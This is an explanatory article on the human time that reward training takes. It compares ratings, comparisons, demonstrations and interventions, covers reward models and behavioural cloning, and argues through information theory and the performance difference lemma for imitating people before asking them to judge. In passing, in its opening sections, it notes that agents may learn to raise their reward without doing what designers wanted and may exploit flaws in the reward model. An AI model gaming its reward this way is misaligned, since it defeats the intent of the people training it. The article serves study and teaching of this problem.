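# Human evaluation time as the bottleneck in reward training, and learning from human behaviour first

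## Training an agent on human judgments, and where the human time goes

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called the agent, to act by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, called the reward, which is high when things went well. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An episode is one attempt at a task from start to finish. Training gradually changes the policy to increase the average total reward per episode. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), by the Interactive Agents Group at the AI company DeepMind, the agent was a robot in a simulated playroom. Its policy produced 15 actions a second, covering mouse movements, key presses and grabbing.

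In chess the rules define winning and losing, so a few lines of code can calculate the reward. Most things people ask of one another come with no such rule. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) gives the example of asking someone "to set a cup down near you". A program that scored the response would have to recognise the request in any wording, accept every reasonable way of fulfilling it, ignore the colour of the cup and decide what counts as "near". *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. It adds that a designer can write a simple formula that roughly captures the goal, but the agent will often learn to increase its reward without doing what the designer wanted.

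A person watching the robot can see at a glance whether the cup is near. In reward feedback, people make judgments like this about the agent's behaviour, and training increases whatever they judge to be good. In the simplest version, a person would reward every action. Christiano and colleagues say this would take too much human time, because agents of this kind need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) adds that learning would stall while the agent waited for each answer, and that people find it hard to score individual actions consistently. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to ask people for less, and for things they can do more easily.

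### Five ways a person can teach

Scoring is the most direct method. A person watches an episode, or a clip from one, and calls it good or bad or places it on a scale. The person needs to recognise good behaviour but need not be able to produce it. Keeping the ratings consistent is difficult, because the person can't see what they called "good" an hour ago. White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, timed 20 volunteers who judged simulated bodies learning to run, swim or do a backflip. With clips of one to two seconds and only two grades, the volunteers gave about 14 ratings a minute. The eight participants in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) generally did not find rating difficult, but some used one of the grades only once, which gives the learner almost no evidence of what that grade means.

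With comparisons, the person picks the better of two clips instead of rating them on a scale. White and colleagues point out that this choice carries only a single bit of information, and the person has no way to say that both clips were bad. The contractors employed by Christiano and colleagues needed three to five seconds per answer for pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds each.

Studies disagree on whether comparing or rating is quicker. Kaufmann and colleagues hold that comparisons are generally easier to give than ratings. White and colleagues' volunteers made only 8.7 comparisons a minute, well below their rate for ratings, and were slowest when the two clips looked almost alike. But *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) found that people judging videos of computer-generated gestures were about six seconds a page faster when comparing than when rating. The answer seems to depend on the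 material, which matters far more than the format. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), participants compared configurations of an assistive robot and got through about 41 pairs in half an hour, or 44 seconds a pair, which is roughly ten times what the short clips took.

Long, free-form episodes are hard to compare because two five-minute sessions in a simulated house may differ in the room, the conversation and the request. Abramson and colleagues therefore had raters mark moments within a single recording. If the request was to put an orange duck on a shelf in the bedroom, a rater would click "positive" when the agent picked up the duck and "negative" when it wandered into the wrong room. A positive mark counts as a judgment that the situation after it is better than the situation before it, so raters are still making comparisons, but between two points in one episode.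 Raters made an average of 14 marks per five-minute episode, or about one for every 21 seconds of video at normal playing speed, though they could skip back and forth. They need to be able to follow a task as it unfolds and recognise partial progress. Abramson and colleagues worry that people will mark the small steps that are easy to judge and miss what matters in the long run.

Demonstration requires a different skill. The person must do the task through the agent's own body or controls while software records what the person sees and does. Christiano and colleagues note that when a robot has many joints and a shape unlike a human's, people may recognise good behaviour but be unable to produce it. The work can also be tiring. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compares answers to NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on workload. People who corrected a robot by moving it with their hands rated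 the physical demand at 31.7 on average, against 3.8 for people who answered comparison questions. The gap is large, but the figures are a rough guide because they come from two separate groups of 12.

Making a recording also takes more human time than its length suggests. For *Zetta-RSR*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 600 demonstrations of household tasks on a real robot, spending 64 hours to produce 24 hours of recordings. Operators had to prepare scenes and deal with failures as well as steer the robot, so a demonstration lasting under two and a half minutes took more than six minutes of work on average. In DeepMind's playroom, each recording needed two people, one to make a request and one to carry it out, so an hour of recorded play took at least two hours of human time.

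Finally, a person can let the agent act and take over when it fails. Abramson and colleagues had a second person watch from the agent's point of view and told them to take control after a clear failure, finish the task and hand control back. This person must be able to demonstrate the task and must pay attention for the whole episode, even when the agent needs no help. The recordings of these takeovers show good behaviour where the agent is weakest. In a milder variant, which *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines as corrective feedback, a person is shown a flawed attempt and asked for a better version.

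### Reward models

A reward model is a neural network that predicts human judgments. People judge a sample of the agent's behaviour, and an algorithm adjusts the network until its scores match their judgments. If a person compared two clips, for example, the one they preferred should get the higher total score. The network can then score anything the agent does, and the agent trains on these scores as it would on any other reward. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the model scored the rest. Acting, judging and fitting the model happened at the same time, so the agent did not have to wait for a person.

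This saving is limited because a reward model is reliable only for behaviour that resembles what people have already judged. Abramson and colleagues describe human judgments in reinforcement learning as local, meaning that they help near the current policy and people have to judge again as training changes it. Otherwise, the agent may find behaviour that the reward model scores highly but a person would not. Christiano and colleagues found that gathering comparisons throughout training kept the agent from exploiting such weaknesses. Nobody can therefore fix the number of judgments in advance, and an agent that starts far from competent behaviour is likely to need new judgments at many points during training.

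### Behavioural cloning

Demonstrations can train a policy without any reward. A recording is a long series of pairs, each containing what the person saw at one moment and what they did next. In behavioural cloning, a network takes in the situation and outputs a probability for every possible action, and training raises the probability of the action the person took. This is ordinary supervised learning, as used to train networks to label photographs, and nobody needs to watch the agent while it learns. Each recording also provides many examples. A one-minute episode in DeepMind's playroom contains 1,800 time steps, each with a record of what the person did, even if they did nothing, whereas a score for the whole episode is one number.

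Cloning has well-known faults. If every recorded driver kept to the middle of the lane, a model trained to copy them has no example to follow when it drifts towards the kerb, and one small error can lead to a larger one. The demonstrators' skill also limits how well the model performs. Learning from judgments avoids this limit, because people can prefer a performance they could never give themselves. This is one reason to combine the two methods, and Kaufmann and colleagues describe demonstrations followed by comparisons as a common sequence.

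### Counting the hours

A fair account of human effort has to include everyone who works on the training. The total has three terms:

total person-hours = demonstration hours + (number of judgments × time per judgment) + hours of correcting and resetting

Demonstration hours include setup as well as recording, and count both people where recording takes two. Time per judgment likewise includes more than the decision itself. In *RIME* (2024), human labellers compared short clips of a simulated hopping robot. The labelling took about 5 minutes, but each labeller had to set aside about 20 because new clips appeared only at intervals. Time per judgment also changes over a session. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) treats a person's exhaustion as part of the state in which feedback arises, and the people who compared assistive-robot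 configurations showed severe fatigue within their half hour. Comparing all 153 pairs would have taken nearly two hours at their pace.

The last term is easy to overlook in simulation, where software restarts each episode without human help, but it can be substantial on real robots. In *IIFL* (2023), a study of robot fleets with human supervisors, each person can help only one robot at a time, either by steering it remotely or by a "hard reset", such as setting a tipped-over delivery robot back on its wheels. *Fleet-DAgger* (2022) tracks these resets and how long robots stand idle until somebody comes.

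A method can shrink one of these terms and enlarge another. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare short clips, whereas earlier researchers had asked them to compare whole attempts. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons, but the human time rose less than tenfold because each answer was much quicker. Zheng and colleagues replaced some demonstrations with supervised robot attempts. Recording 600 demonstrations took them 64 person-hours. In the alternative, they recorded 300 in 32 person-hours, then had four robots collect further attempts largely by themselves under one operator, which added about 6 person-hours and brought the total to about 38. If they had counted only supervision, the alternative would have seemed to take more human time, at about 6 hours against none.

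A fair comparison of human hours also has to account for how well each agent performs. *IIFL* divides the fleet's average performance by the human effort spent on it, a ratio called return on human effort. With one of the two robot models Zheng and colleagues tested, the system that needed fewer hours also performed better. The 38-hour system succeeded in 82.8% of attempts and the 64-hour system in 68.4%, although the first figure includes help from a supervising program.

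A set of recorded demonstrations can train many agents, so a laboratory can spread the human time spent making them over several projects. Judgments of one agent's behaviour lose value as the policy changes, for the reason Abramson and colleagues give. This favours demonstrations, but only when there are several projects and their agents share the same controls and much the same tasks.

The Interactive Agents Group proposed in 2020 that an agent should first learn to act like a person from recordings, and that people should judge it only afterwards. Some training before human evaluation is fairly common in robotics. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point to five studies that trained a policy before collecting any human feedback, and note that such training can consist of trial and error in simulation,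 which takes no demonstrator's time. Recording human behaviour does take people's time, sometimes a great deal of it. An agent that has learned from these recordings may well need fewer judgments and fewer rescues than one that starts from nothing. Does learning from human behaviour first reduce total person-hours, or only the hours spent on evaluation?

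## The argument for imitating people before asking them to judge

The Interactive Agents Group argued for starting with imitation early in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*. The group reasoned that human judgments teach very little to an agent that almost always fails, and that copying people is a quicker way to make it competent enough to be worth judging. The paper's experiments concern imitation, so the claim about judgments rests on reasoning alone. That reasoning has five steps, some much stronger than others.

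### What a verdict can teach

The group starts with an assumption that favours human evaluation: the person sees only clear cases, and every episode is plainly a success or plainly a failure. Information theory sets an upper limit on what such a verdict can teach. Its unit is the bit. A fair coin toss holds one bit of uncertainty, while a coin that lands heads 999 times in 1,000 holds almost none, because anyone can guess the result. Entropy, written H, is the average uncertainty about an outcome. If Y is the verdict and p is the chance that the agent succeeds in an episode, then

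H[Y] = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Now let B stand for the agent's behaviour during the episode. The mutual information I[B;Y] is the amount that the verdict reveals about the behaviour. A footnote in the paper gives the limit:

I[B;Y] = H[Y] − H[Y|B] ≤ H[Y]

H[Y|B] is the uncertainty about the verdict that remains after seeing the behaviour. It is zero if the judge always gives the same verdict on the same behaviour, and positive otherwise. In both cases, a verdict can't carry more information than its entropy, which is close to zero when almost every episode fails. If all the verdicts are the same, they provide no information to train on.

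The second step in the argument is that an agent with success probability p needs about 1/p trials, on average, to succeed once. In the group's example, p is 0.001, so the evaluator would have a success to reward only after roughly 1,000 trials.

DeepMind didn't convert these trials into hours, so the table below is an illustration. It assumes that each of the agent's episodes lasts 55 seconds, the average length of DeepMind's playroom recordings, and that a person watches each one once at normal speed.

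| Chance of success (p) | Watching time per success | Watching time per failure | Most that one verdict can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 15 hours | 55 seconds | 0.011 bits |
| 0.01 | 92 minutes | 56 seconds | 0.08 bits |
| 0.1 | 9 minutes | 61 seconds | 0.47 bits |
| 0.5 | 110 seconds | 110 seconds | 1 bit |
| 0.75 | 73 seconds | 220 seconds | 0.81 bits |
| 0.99 | 56 seconds | 92 minutes | 0.08 bits |

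The 15 hours in the first row is an average, and the wait can be much longer. An agent with p = 0.001 has a 37% chance of failing 1,000 times in a row. An evaluator who wants to be 95% sure of seeing at least one success has to plan for about 3,000 episodes, or 46 hours.

The long wait and the tiny number of bits are part of the same obstacle. Successes are rare, which makes the wait long and is also the main reason the average verdict is uninformative. At p = 0.001, a success carries about 10 bits and a failure about 0.0014, so most of the information arrives with the rare success.

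Assuming that cases are clear makes reward training look easier than it is. If only one episode in 1,000 succeeds and the judge wrongly passes one failure in a hundred, about ten failures get a good verdict along with the one success, and training mostly reinforces failures.

In the last row of the table, where the success rate is 99%, a yes-or-no verdict carries as little information as it did at 1%, and the evaluator watches for an hour and a half between failures. Yes-or-no judgments are therefore most useful in a middle range of success rates, a consequence the group doesn't draw. A behavioural prior can bring an agent into that range, but successful training will eventually raise its success rate above it, and evaluators will then need harder tasks or finer questions. This is less of a problem than a very low success rate, because an agent that succeeds 99 times in 100 already has good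 behaviour to fall back on.

Engineers who train language models run into the same limits. In one common method, the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. Every attempt in every group failed, so the model learned nothing. It would also have learned nothing from groups in which every attempt succeeded. With eight attempts to a group, a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time would produce a success in only about one group in 125, and a model that succeeds 99% of the time would produce a failure in about one group in 13.

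### Comparing one failure with another

A person who sees two failures can often tell which was the better attempt. The group accepts this, citing Christiano and colleagues, and agrees that such comparisons can start to improve an untrained agent. But it expects the improvement to plateau early, and expects evaluators to have to give far more judgments before the agent becomes tolerable. The group offers no calculation to support this forecast.

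Comparisons do change the arithmetic of the first two steps. If evaluators choose the left-hand clip about half the time, their answers have an entropy of about one bit, however bad the agent is. But entropy is only an upper limit on the information the agent receives. If two clips show a robot twitching aimlessly in different corners of a room, the evaluator may as well toss a coin. The answer still has an entropy of one bit, but seeing the clips doesn't help predict it, so H[Y|B] is also one bit and the agent receives no information. Comparing two failures gives the agent information only if they differ in ways that people can see and agree on.

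Plateaus are well established. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) gives two small examples. In the first, an agent must get from one end of a row of states to a goal at the other. In each state, two actions move it back and one moves it forward. An agent that acts at random needs 3(2ⁿ − n − 1) steps on average, where n is the length of the row. For n = 50, this is on the order of 10¹⁵ steps, which would take millions of years at the playroom robot's 15 actions a second. Until the agent reaches the goal, it gets no reward from which to learn how to change its policy.

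This is a serious problem for anyone who rewards only final success, but much less of one for comparisons, because a person could prefer the clip in which the agent got further along the row.

The second example is harder to escape in this way. An agent moves between two states, i and j, and starts out spending 80% of its time in i. Training teaches it to collect reward by staying in i, so it visits j less and learns more slowly there. The probability that the agent is in j falls from 0.2 to as little as 10⁻⁷, and the average reward barely changes for a very long time. People who reward visible progress could lead an agent into a similar trap. Evaluators will prefer a robot that stands close to a cup and faces it over one that wanders about, and training may then remove the clumsy movements that would occasionally have ended in a grasp. Finding out how often this happens with human comparisons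 will take experiments, because a two-state example can't show it.

### Feedback in the places an expert goes

For its fourth step the group uses the performance difference lemma, an exact formula for how much better one policy does than another. Kakade and Langford proved a version of it, and Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis, developed its consequences. In slightly simplified notation, the lemma is

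V(expert) − V(agent) = Σₛ d(s) × Σₐ [e(a|s) − π(a|s)] × Q(s,a)

The symbols have these meanings:

- V is the total reward that a policy earns in an episode, on average.
- s is a state, meaning the situation at one moment, and a is an action. Each Σ is a sum, over all states or over all actions.
- d(s) is the number of times the expert is in state s during an episode, on average.
- e(a|s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s, and π(a|s) is the same probability for the agent.
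- Q(s,a) is the total reward the agent can expect from that moment on if it takes action a in state s and then follows its own policy.

The formula weights each state by how often the expert visits it, not how often the agent does. Kakade and Langford have an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) because they discount rewards by γ per step. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the version for episodes of fixed length, which doesn't have this factor and matches the formula above if the state includes the time remaining.

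A made-up task with two decisions shows how the sum works. A robot earns a reward of 1 for picking up a toy duck and putting it on a shelf. The expert always succeeds. The untrained agent picks up the duck in one episode out of ten and, once it is holding the duck, gets it onto the shelf one time in a hundred. It therefore succeeds in one episode out of 1,000, and the gap is 0.999. At the first decision, the expert's chance of picking up the duck is 0.9 higher, but picking it up is worth only 0.01 because the agent so rarely gets it onto the shelf, so this decision contributes 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 to the gap. At the second decision, the expert's chance of success is 0.99 higher and success is worth 1, which contributes 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. Nearly the whole gap comes from what the agent does once it is holding the duck, a point the expert reaches in every episode and the agent reaches in only one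 out of ten.

Kakade calls the problem a "mismeasure". Many training methods follow the gradient, which is the direction of change that raises the average reward fastest. The gradient weights each state by how often the agent visits it, while the gap depends on which states the expert visits. The untrained duck-carrier holds a duck in a tenth of its episodes, so if it gets slightly better at shelving, its overall success rate rises by only a tenth of that improvement. A gradient can be very small because the policy is excellent or because the policy is hopeless and never gets near the states where it could improve.

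The group goes too far in concluding that performance will stay poor until the agent learns to behave well in "exactly the same distribution of environment states" that an expert visits. The lemma equates the performance gap with a sum whose terms can cancel. Suppose that two routes to the shelf are equally good, and that the expert always goes left while the agent always goes right and succeeds. The agent would be lost on the left-hand route, which adds 1 to the sum. But at the fork it does better to avoid a route on which it would fail, which subtracts 1. The gap is zero, although the agent has never learned to act in the states the expert visits. Copying the expert is therefore only one way to close the gap, and it works because every term is zero when e(a|s) equals π(a|s).

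Kakade and Langford instead proposed starting episodes from a wider range of states, and suggested choosing states that a good policy tends to visit. If the duck-carrying robot starts with the duck already in its hand, it succeeds once in 100 episodes instead of once in 1,000, and the evaluator waits 92 minutes for a success instead of 15 hours. Once the robot can reliably shelve a duck it is holding, it succeeds in about one in ten episodes from the usual starting point. Their guarantee for the final policy depends on the largest ratio between how often an optimal policy visits a state and how often training visits it, which is an early measure of coverage.

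People often know enough to choose such starting points. Kakade notes that engineers tend to have an idea of the path they want a robot to follow. He also mentions a helicopter project in which a pilot flew by remote control to collect data in conditions the researchers couldn't otherwise have reached. They used those flights to build a model of how the helicopter moves, so the pilot's skill helped even though nobody cloned it. A simulator can start an episode anywhere without human effort. With a physical robot, somebody has to put the duck in its hand every time, so resetting takes up some of the time saved on evaluation.

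### Ways to shorten the wait

The 1/p rule holds for an agent that gets nothing for partial success, on a task that never gets easier. Either condition can be changed. Suppose a task has three stages and an untrained agent gets through each with probability 1/10. It completes the task once in 1,000 episodes. If an evaluator rewards each stage separately, the first reward comes after about ten episodes. Once the agent has mastered that stage, it needs about ten more to get through the second for the first time, and the same again for the third. These waits add up to about 30 episodes rather than 1,000, because the agent no longer has to get through all three stages by chance in a single episode. Mastering each stage takes further practice, which this total doesn't include.

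People can give this kind of credit because they recognise a step in the right direction, as the raters did when they marked moments of progress in the playroom recordings. Software that infers progress from final successes can't do this when there are none. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) compares four training methods on a task that a language model could not solve at the outset. Two of the methods estimate the worth of an intermediate step by letting the model continue from it several times and checking the results. None of the four ever earned a reward, although those two trained for about five times as long as the others. In a second setting, where the model began with a success rate of around 20%, all the methods solved the task. The experiment doesn't show that credit from a person who can see progress directly would also fail.

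Easier tasks can also get training started. The fix for the run stuck at zero in *What Broke & Why* was an easier task, followed by a curriculum of increasingly difficult tasks. A check before each run tests whether the model's attempts at a task get different scores. The fix worked on a language model that had already learned a great deal from human text, so it isn't evidence about an agent that starts from nothing.

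Replacing a yes-or-no verdict with five grades raises the maximum information per rating from 1 bit to 2.3, but only if raters use all five grades about equally often. If 999 episodes in 1,000 get the lowest grade, the maximum is about 0.013 bits, barely more than the 0.011 for a yes-or-no verdict. The extra grades help when failures differ in quality, because raters can then give partial credit.

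Evaluators also don't need to watch every failed episode to the end. An evaluator who can dismiss a hopeless episode in five seconds can get through 1,000 of them in under an hour and a half, and software can discard the episodes in which the robot never touched anything.

With all these shortcuts, needing 1,000 full viewings per success begins to look like the result of a badly designed experiment. But the shortcuts take human work too, because somebody has to think of the stages, prepare easier versions of the task or choose the starting positions. That is feasible for a task with a duck and a shelf, but much less so for the agent DeepMind wanted, which had to respond to whatever a person might type.

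### How good the copy has to be

In the fifth step, the group concludes that imitation should come first. The result is a behavioural prior, which the group defines as a model that produces human-like responses in a variety of interactive contexts. If the model copied the expert perfectly, the gap in the lemma would disappear, but real copies make mistakes, and one mistake tends to lead to another.

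Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how far such errors can compound. Suppose a cloned policy departs from the expert's action with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, and each step of a task has a loss between 0 and 1 depending on how badly it goes. Over T steps, the clone's total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that may go wrong afterwards. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the bound is tight, since the extra loss grows with the square of T in some problems.

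People in the playroom took 28 seconds on average to carry out a request, which is 420 actions at the robot's rate of 15 a second. If a clone chose wrongly once in 1,000 actions, the bound would allow the equivalent of 176 lost steps out of 420. If it chose wrongly at least once in every 420 actions, the bound would allow the equivalent of all 420 steps being lost.

The clone loses fewer steps if its mistakes are easy to repair. Suppose that any single wrong action loses at most u steps when an expert takes over afterwards, and that ε now measures the clone's error rate in the situations it reaches by itself. The total loss is then at most uTε steps. With u = 10 and the same error rate, the loss falls from 176 steps to about four. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) to train a clone with a low error rate in its own situations. In each round, the clone acts, an expert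 supplies the action they would have taken in each situation it reached, and the clone trains again on all the data collected so far. DAgger did better than earlier methods in tests on a racing game with a human expert, and on Super Mario Bros. with a computer planner as the expert. It needs an expert who keeps working after the first recordings, and this time should be counted in the total as correction. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, u grows with T and the improvement is lost.

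How badly errors compound also depends on the type of action. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, explain that errors compound fairly mildly when the agent chooses from a fixed list, such as moves in chess or words in a sentence. The errors then grow no faster than a power of the task's length, and with a suitable training objective the length may not matter at all. Robots control continuous quantities, such as how far to turn a joint, and a learner can't match an expert's continuous actions exactly. A simple policy responds smoothly to the current state with one definite action, or with that action plus fixed noise. Its error can grow exponentially with the task's length, even in a system that settles down by itself after a disturbance.

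The proof uses two systems that the learner can't distinguish using the demonstrations. The expert behaviour that stabilises one fails to stabilise the other, so a learner that copies the recorded actions closely will destabilise one of them. In a simulation of such a system by Simchowitz and colleagues, sending no control signal led to larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy.

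Robotics researchers already use techniques that reduce the problem. With action chunking, a policy commits to a short sequence of actions at a time. A diffusion policy samples its actions from a flexible probability distribution instead of always giving one answer. Both helped in the simulation. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary cloning works well if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. In unstable systems, however, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case.

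*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives worst-case rates for how a policy's error grows. If the policy looks only at the current state, the error can multiply by as much as 2ᴴ over H steps. If it commits to k actions at a time, the limit is on the order of (k + 1)^(H/k). Over 40 steps with chunks of eight, that is roughly 59,000 instead of a trillion. The benefit doesn't depend on making fewer decisions, because a policy that picks every action separately, but from states it saw a few steps earlier, gets the same reduction.

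Compounding errors do less damage to the 2020 argument than one might conclude from these numbers, because a behavioural prior only has to succeed often enough for human judgments to be informative. As a rough illustration, suppose that certain mistakes make an episode fail and that a clone makes one every 60 actions on average. Over 420 actions, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If it makes such a mistake only once in 600 actions, it succeeds about half the time. That is too unreliable for a household robot but ideal as a starting point for human evaluation, because a yes-or-no verdict gives the most information when success and failure are equally likely.

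The same illustration shows a limit of imitation. On a task ten times as long (a little under five minutes), the better clone is back to about one success in 1,000, so success is still rare on longer tasks. To improve on that, either the agent has to learn to recover from its mistakes or people have to judge parts of an episode instead of the whole.

### What the recordings cost

When the group called human evaluation "prohibitively inefficient", it didn't compare the time evaluation takes with the time demonstrations take. The figures above allow a crude comparison. A 55-second recording with two people takes 110 seconds of human time and normally contains a success. At p = 0.001, an evaluator spends 15 hours to see one success, about 500 times as long. Watching and recording take equal human time per success when the agent succeeds half the time. Preparation would add to the recording time,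 and quickly dismissing failures would reduce the watching time, but at p = 0.001 neither comes close to a factor of 500.

That heavily favours imitation, but a laboratory wants a competent agent, not just a number of successes. The entropy bound, the 1/p rule and the performance difference lemma don't give the number of demonstrations needed to make a clone succeed half the time. DeepMind recorded 610,608 two-person episodes, which took about 18,700 person-hours. In that time, evaluators could have watched an agent with p = 0.001 succeed some 1,200 times. That might well be enough to get training under way on a single task, but it would be far too few for the roughly 320,000 different requests in DeepMind's recordings. The case for imitation as a way to save human time is therefore strongest for an agent that has to do many things, and it depends on how many demonstrations the clone needs,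 which only experiments can show.

### The same dispute over language models

In 2025, people applied the 2020 reasoning again, this time to computing power. A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a vast amount of human text, which is a form of behavioural cloning. Many models then go through reinforcement learning on problems that software can check. People began to ask how many bits a model learns from each sample in the two kinds of training.

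If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 1 in 100,000, seeing that token provides about 17 bits. If the model instead guesses and receives only a right-or-wrong verdict, it gets about 0.0002 bits on average. This comparison doesn't hold at every success rate, because the 17 bits are the surprise at one particular outcome, while the second figure is an average over outcomes. At high success rates, it makes a verdict appear to teach more than the correct answer does, which can't be right because anyone who knows the correct answer can also work out the verdict.

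Suppose a model gives three possible words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. On average, seeing the correct word provides 1.49 bits of information, while guessing according to those probabilities and hearing "right" or "wrong" provides 0.91. If there are only two possible words, the two methods provide the same amount, since ruling out one word reveals the other. Demonstrations therefore have the greatest advantage when there are many ways to act and few of them are right, as is normally the case for a robot in a furnished room.

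Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much information large models can get from predicting text and from reinforcement learning. Predicting text provides at most 16 bits per token early in training and perhaps 3 later on. In reinforcement learning, an attempt at a hard reasoning problem can run to more than 10,000 tokens, and an attempt at a long software task perhaps to a million, but each attempt provides at most one bit, indicating success or failure. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per hour of computation. He notes that the bit counts are upper limits, that scores for partial success could raise the figure for reinforcement learning, and that some bits are much more useful than others. He expects models trained this way to become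 very good at the tasks they practise and improve little elsewhere.

That last caveat, about how useful each bit is, became the main reply in 2026. Reinforcement learning often takes a language model from barely managing a type of task to doing it almost perfectly within a few hundred or a few thousand training steps, which is hard to reconcile with a millionfold disadvantage. The proposed explanation is that reward provides few bits but all of them concern the task, whereas a model that predicts text must also account for many words that don't affect whether the answer is right. One piece of evidence is that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts, which provides a signal at every token, tends to work less well than reinforcement learning.

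The reply also applies to recordings of physical tasks. Someone who fetches a cup also hesitates, glances out of the window and takes a favourite route round the table, and cloning trains the agent to reproduce all of it. A verdict on whether the cup arrived doesn't depend on these details. The 1,800 time steps in a minute of playroom recording are therefore far less useful than 1,800 verdicts, though nobody has a good estimate of how much less.

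The central claim from 2020 still holds under this defence of reinforcement learning. A few well-targeted bits of reward can adjust a model that is already close to succeeding, but they can't teach it a language from scratch. The model needs a workable success rate before reward training begins, so laboratories often add a stage of "mid-training" on material that resembles the intended task. The disagreement is over how useful each bit of reward is after that.

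Bits per hour of computation are also a poor guide to human time. When software checks the answers, a million failed attempts use electricity but no human time. Even when people check the answers, a reward model can extend each judgment to many episodes that nobody watches. The 1/p calculation leaves this out because it assumes that a person looks at every trial.

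## Teaching a simulated robot from nothing with an hour of comparisons

In 2017 a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips without being shown one. It started by moving at random, and from time to time a person picked whichever of two short clips came closer to a backflip. The robot learned the backflip from about 900 of these choices. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that this took less than an hour of the person's time, while the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours. The experiment, by Christiano and colleagues, is the strongest evidence that people can start judging an agent before it can do anything. The Interactive Agents Group knew of it in 2020 but expected agents trained this way to stop improving early.

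### Rewarding an agent live

Researchers had already tried letting a person reward an agent while it acts. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had people train a program to play Tetris by approving or disapproving of its moves. The program learns to predict how much approval each possible move would get, and makes the move with the highest prediction. It doesn't look further ahead, because Knox and Stone assumed the trainer had already thought about the consequences. Repeated disapproval lowers a move's predicted approval until another move ranks first, so criticism alone makes the program try new moves.

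In Knox and Stone's *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), nine people trained Tetris-playing programs in this way. By their third game, the programs cleared 66 lines on average. A program that learned from the game's own score cleared about 5 lines by its third game and peaked at 50 after 120 games. In their instructions, Knox and Stone told the trainers to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of training. Other programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines without a trainer, but they needed thousands of games.

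In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) extended the method to an agent whose only input is the screen. After 15 minutes of live feedback, it played the Atari game Bowling better than people. Reinforcement learning methods that had trained for days scored between 35 and 70 out of a possible 270.

These agents start from nothing and need very little human time, but someone has to watch while they learn. That is practical for a game an agent can learn in a few thousand steps, but Christiano and colleagues note that it is impractical for one that takes thousands of hours of play.

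Live rewards are also hard to interpret. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, so a move that earned approval early on earns none later. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, describe a method called COACH that accounts for this by treating each reward as a judgment of whether an action was better or worse than the agent's current behaviour. Comparisons don't require the trainer to keep a fixed standard.

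### Acting, asking and fitting the reward model

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes in parallel:

1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the reward predicted by the current reward model.
2. Software picks pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour and sends them to a person, who can choose one, call a tie or answer "can't tell".
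3. A learning algorithm adjusts the reward model to fit the answers collected so far.

The researchers took care that the agent could learn its goal only from people. They blacked out the score on the Atari screens. They also stopped ending episodes when a robot fell over, because an agent can learn from such an ending that falling is bad.

The third process has to turn choices between clips into a reward for each moment. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise preferences. Let R₁ be the sum of the rewards that the model predicts for every step of the first clip, and R₂ the same sum for the second. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

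P₁ = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

P₁ depends only on the difference between the two sums. If they are equal, P₁ is 50%. If the first is higher by 1, P₁ is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, P₁ is 95%. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Training minimises the following loss, added up over all the answers:

loss = −[μ₁ × log P₁ + μ₂ × log P₂]

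Here P₂ is 1 − P₁. If the person chose the first clip, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. For a tie, both are 0.5, which pulls the two sums together. The software discards "can't tell" answers. If the model gave the first clip a 73% chance, the loss is 0.31 when the person chooses that clip and 1.31 when they choose the other. Each correction raises the chosen clip's sum and lowers the rejected clip's, in proportion to how unexpected the answer was. The network can't identify from one answer which step of a clip made the difference, but over hundreds of answers it can pick out what the preferred clips have in common.

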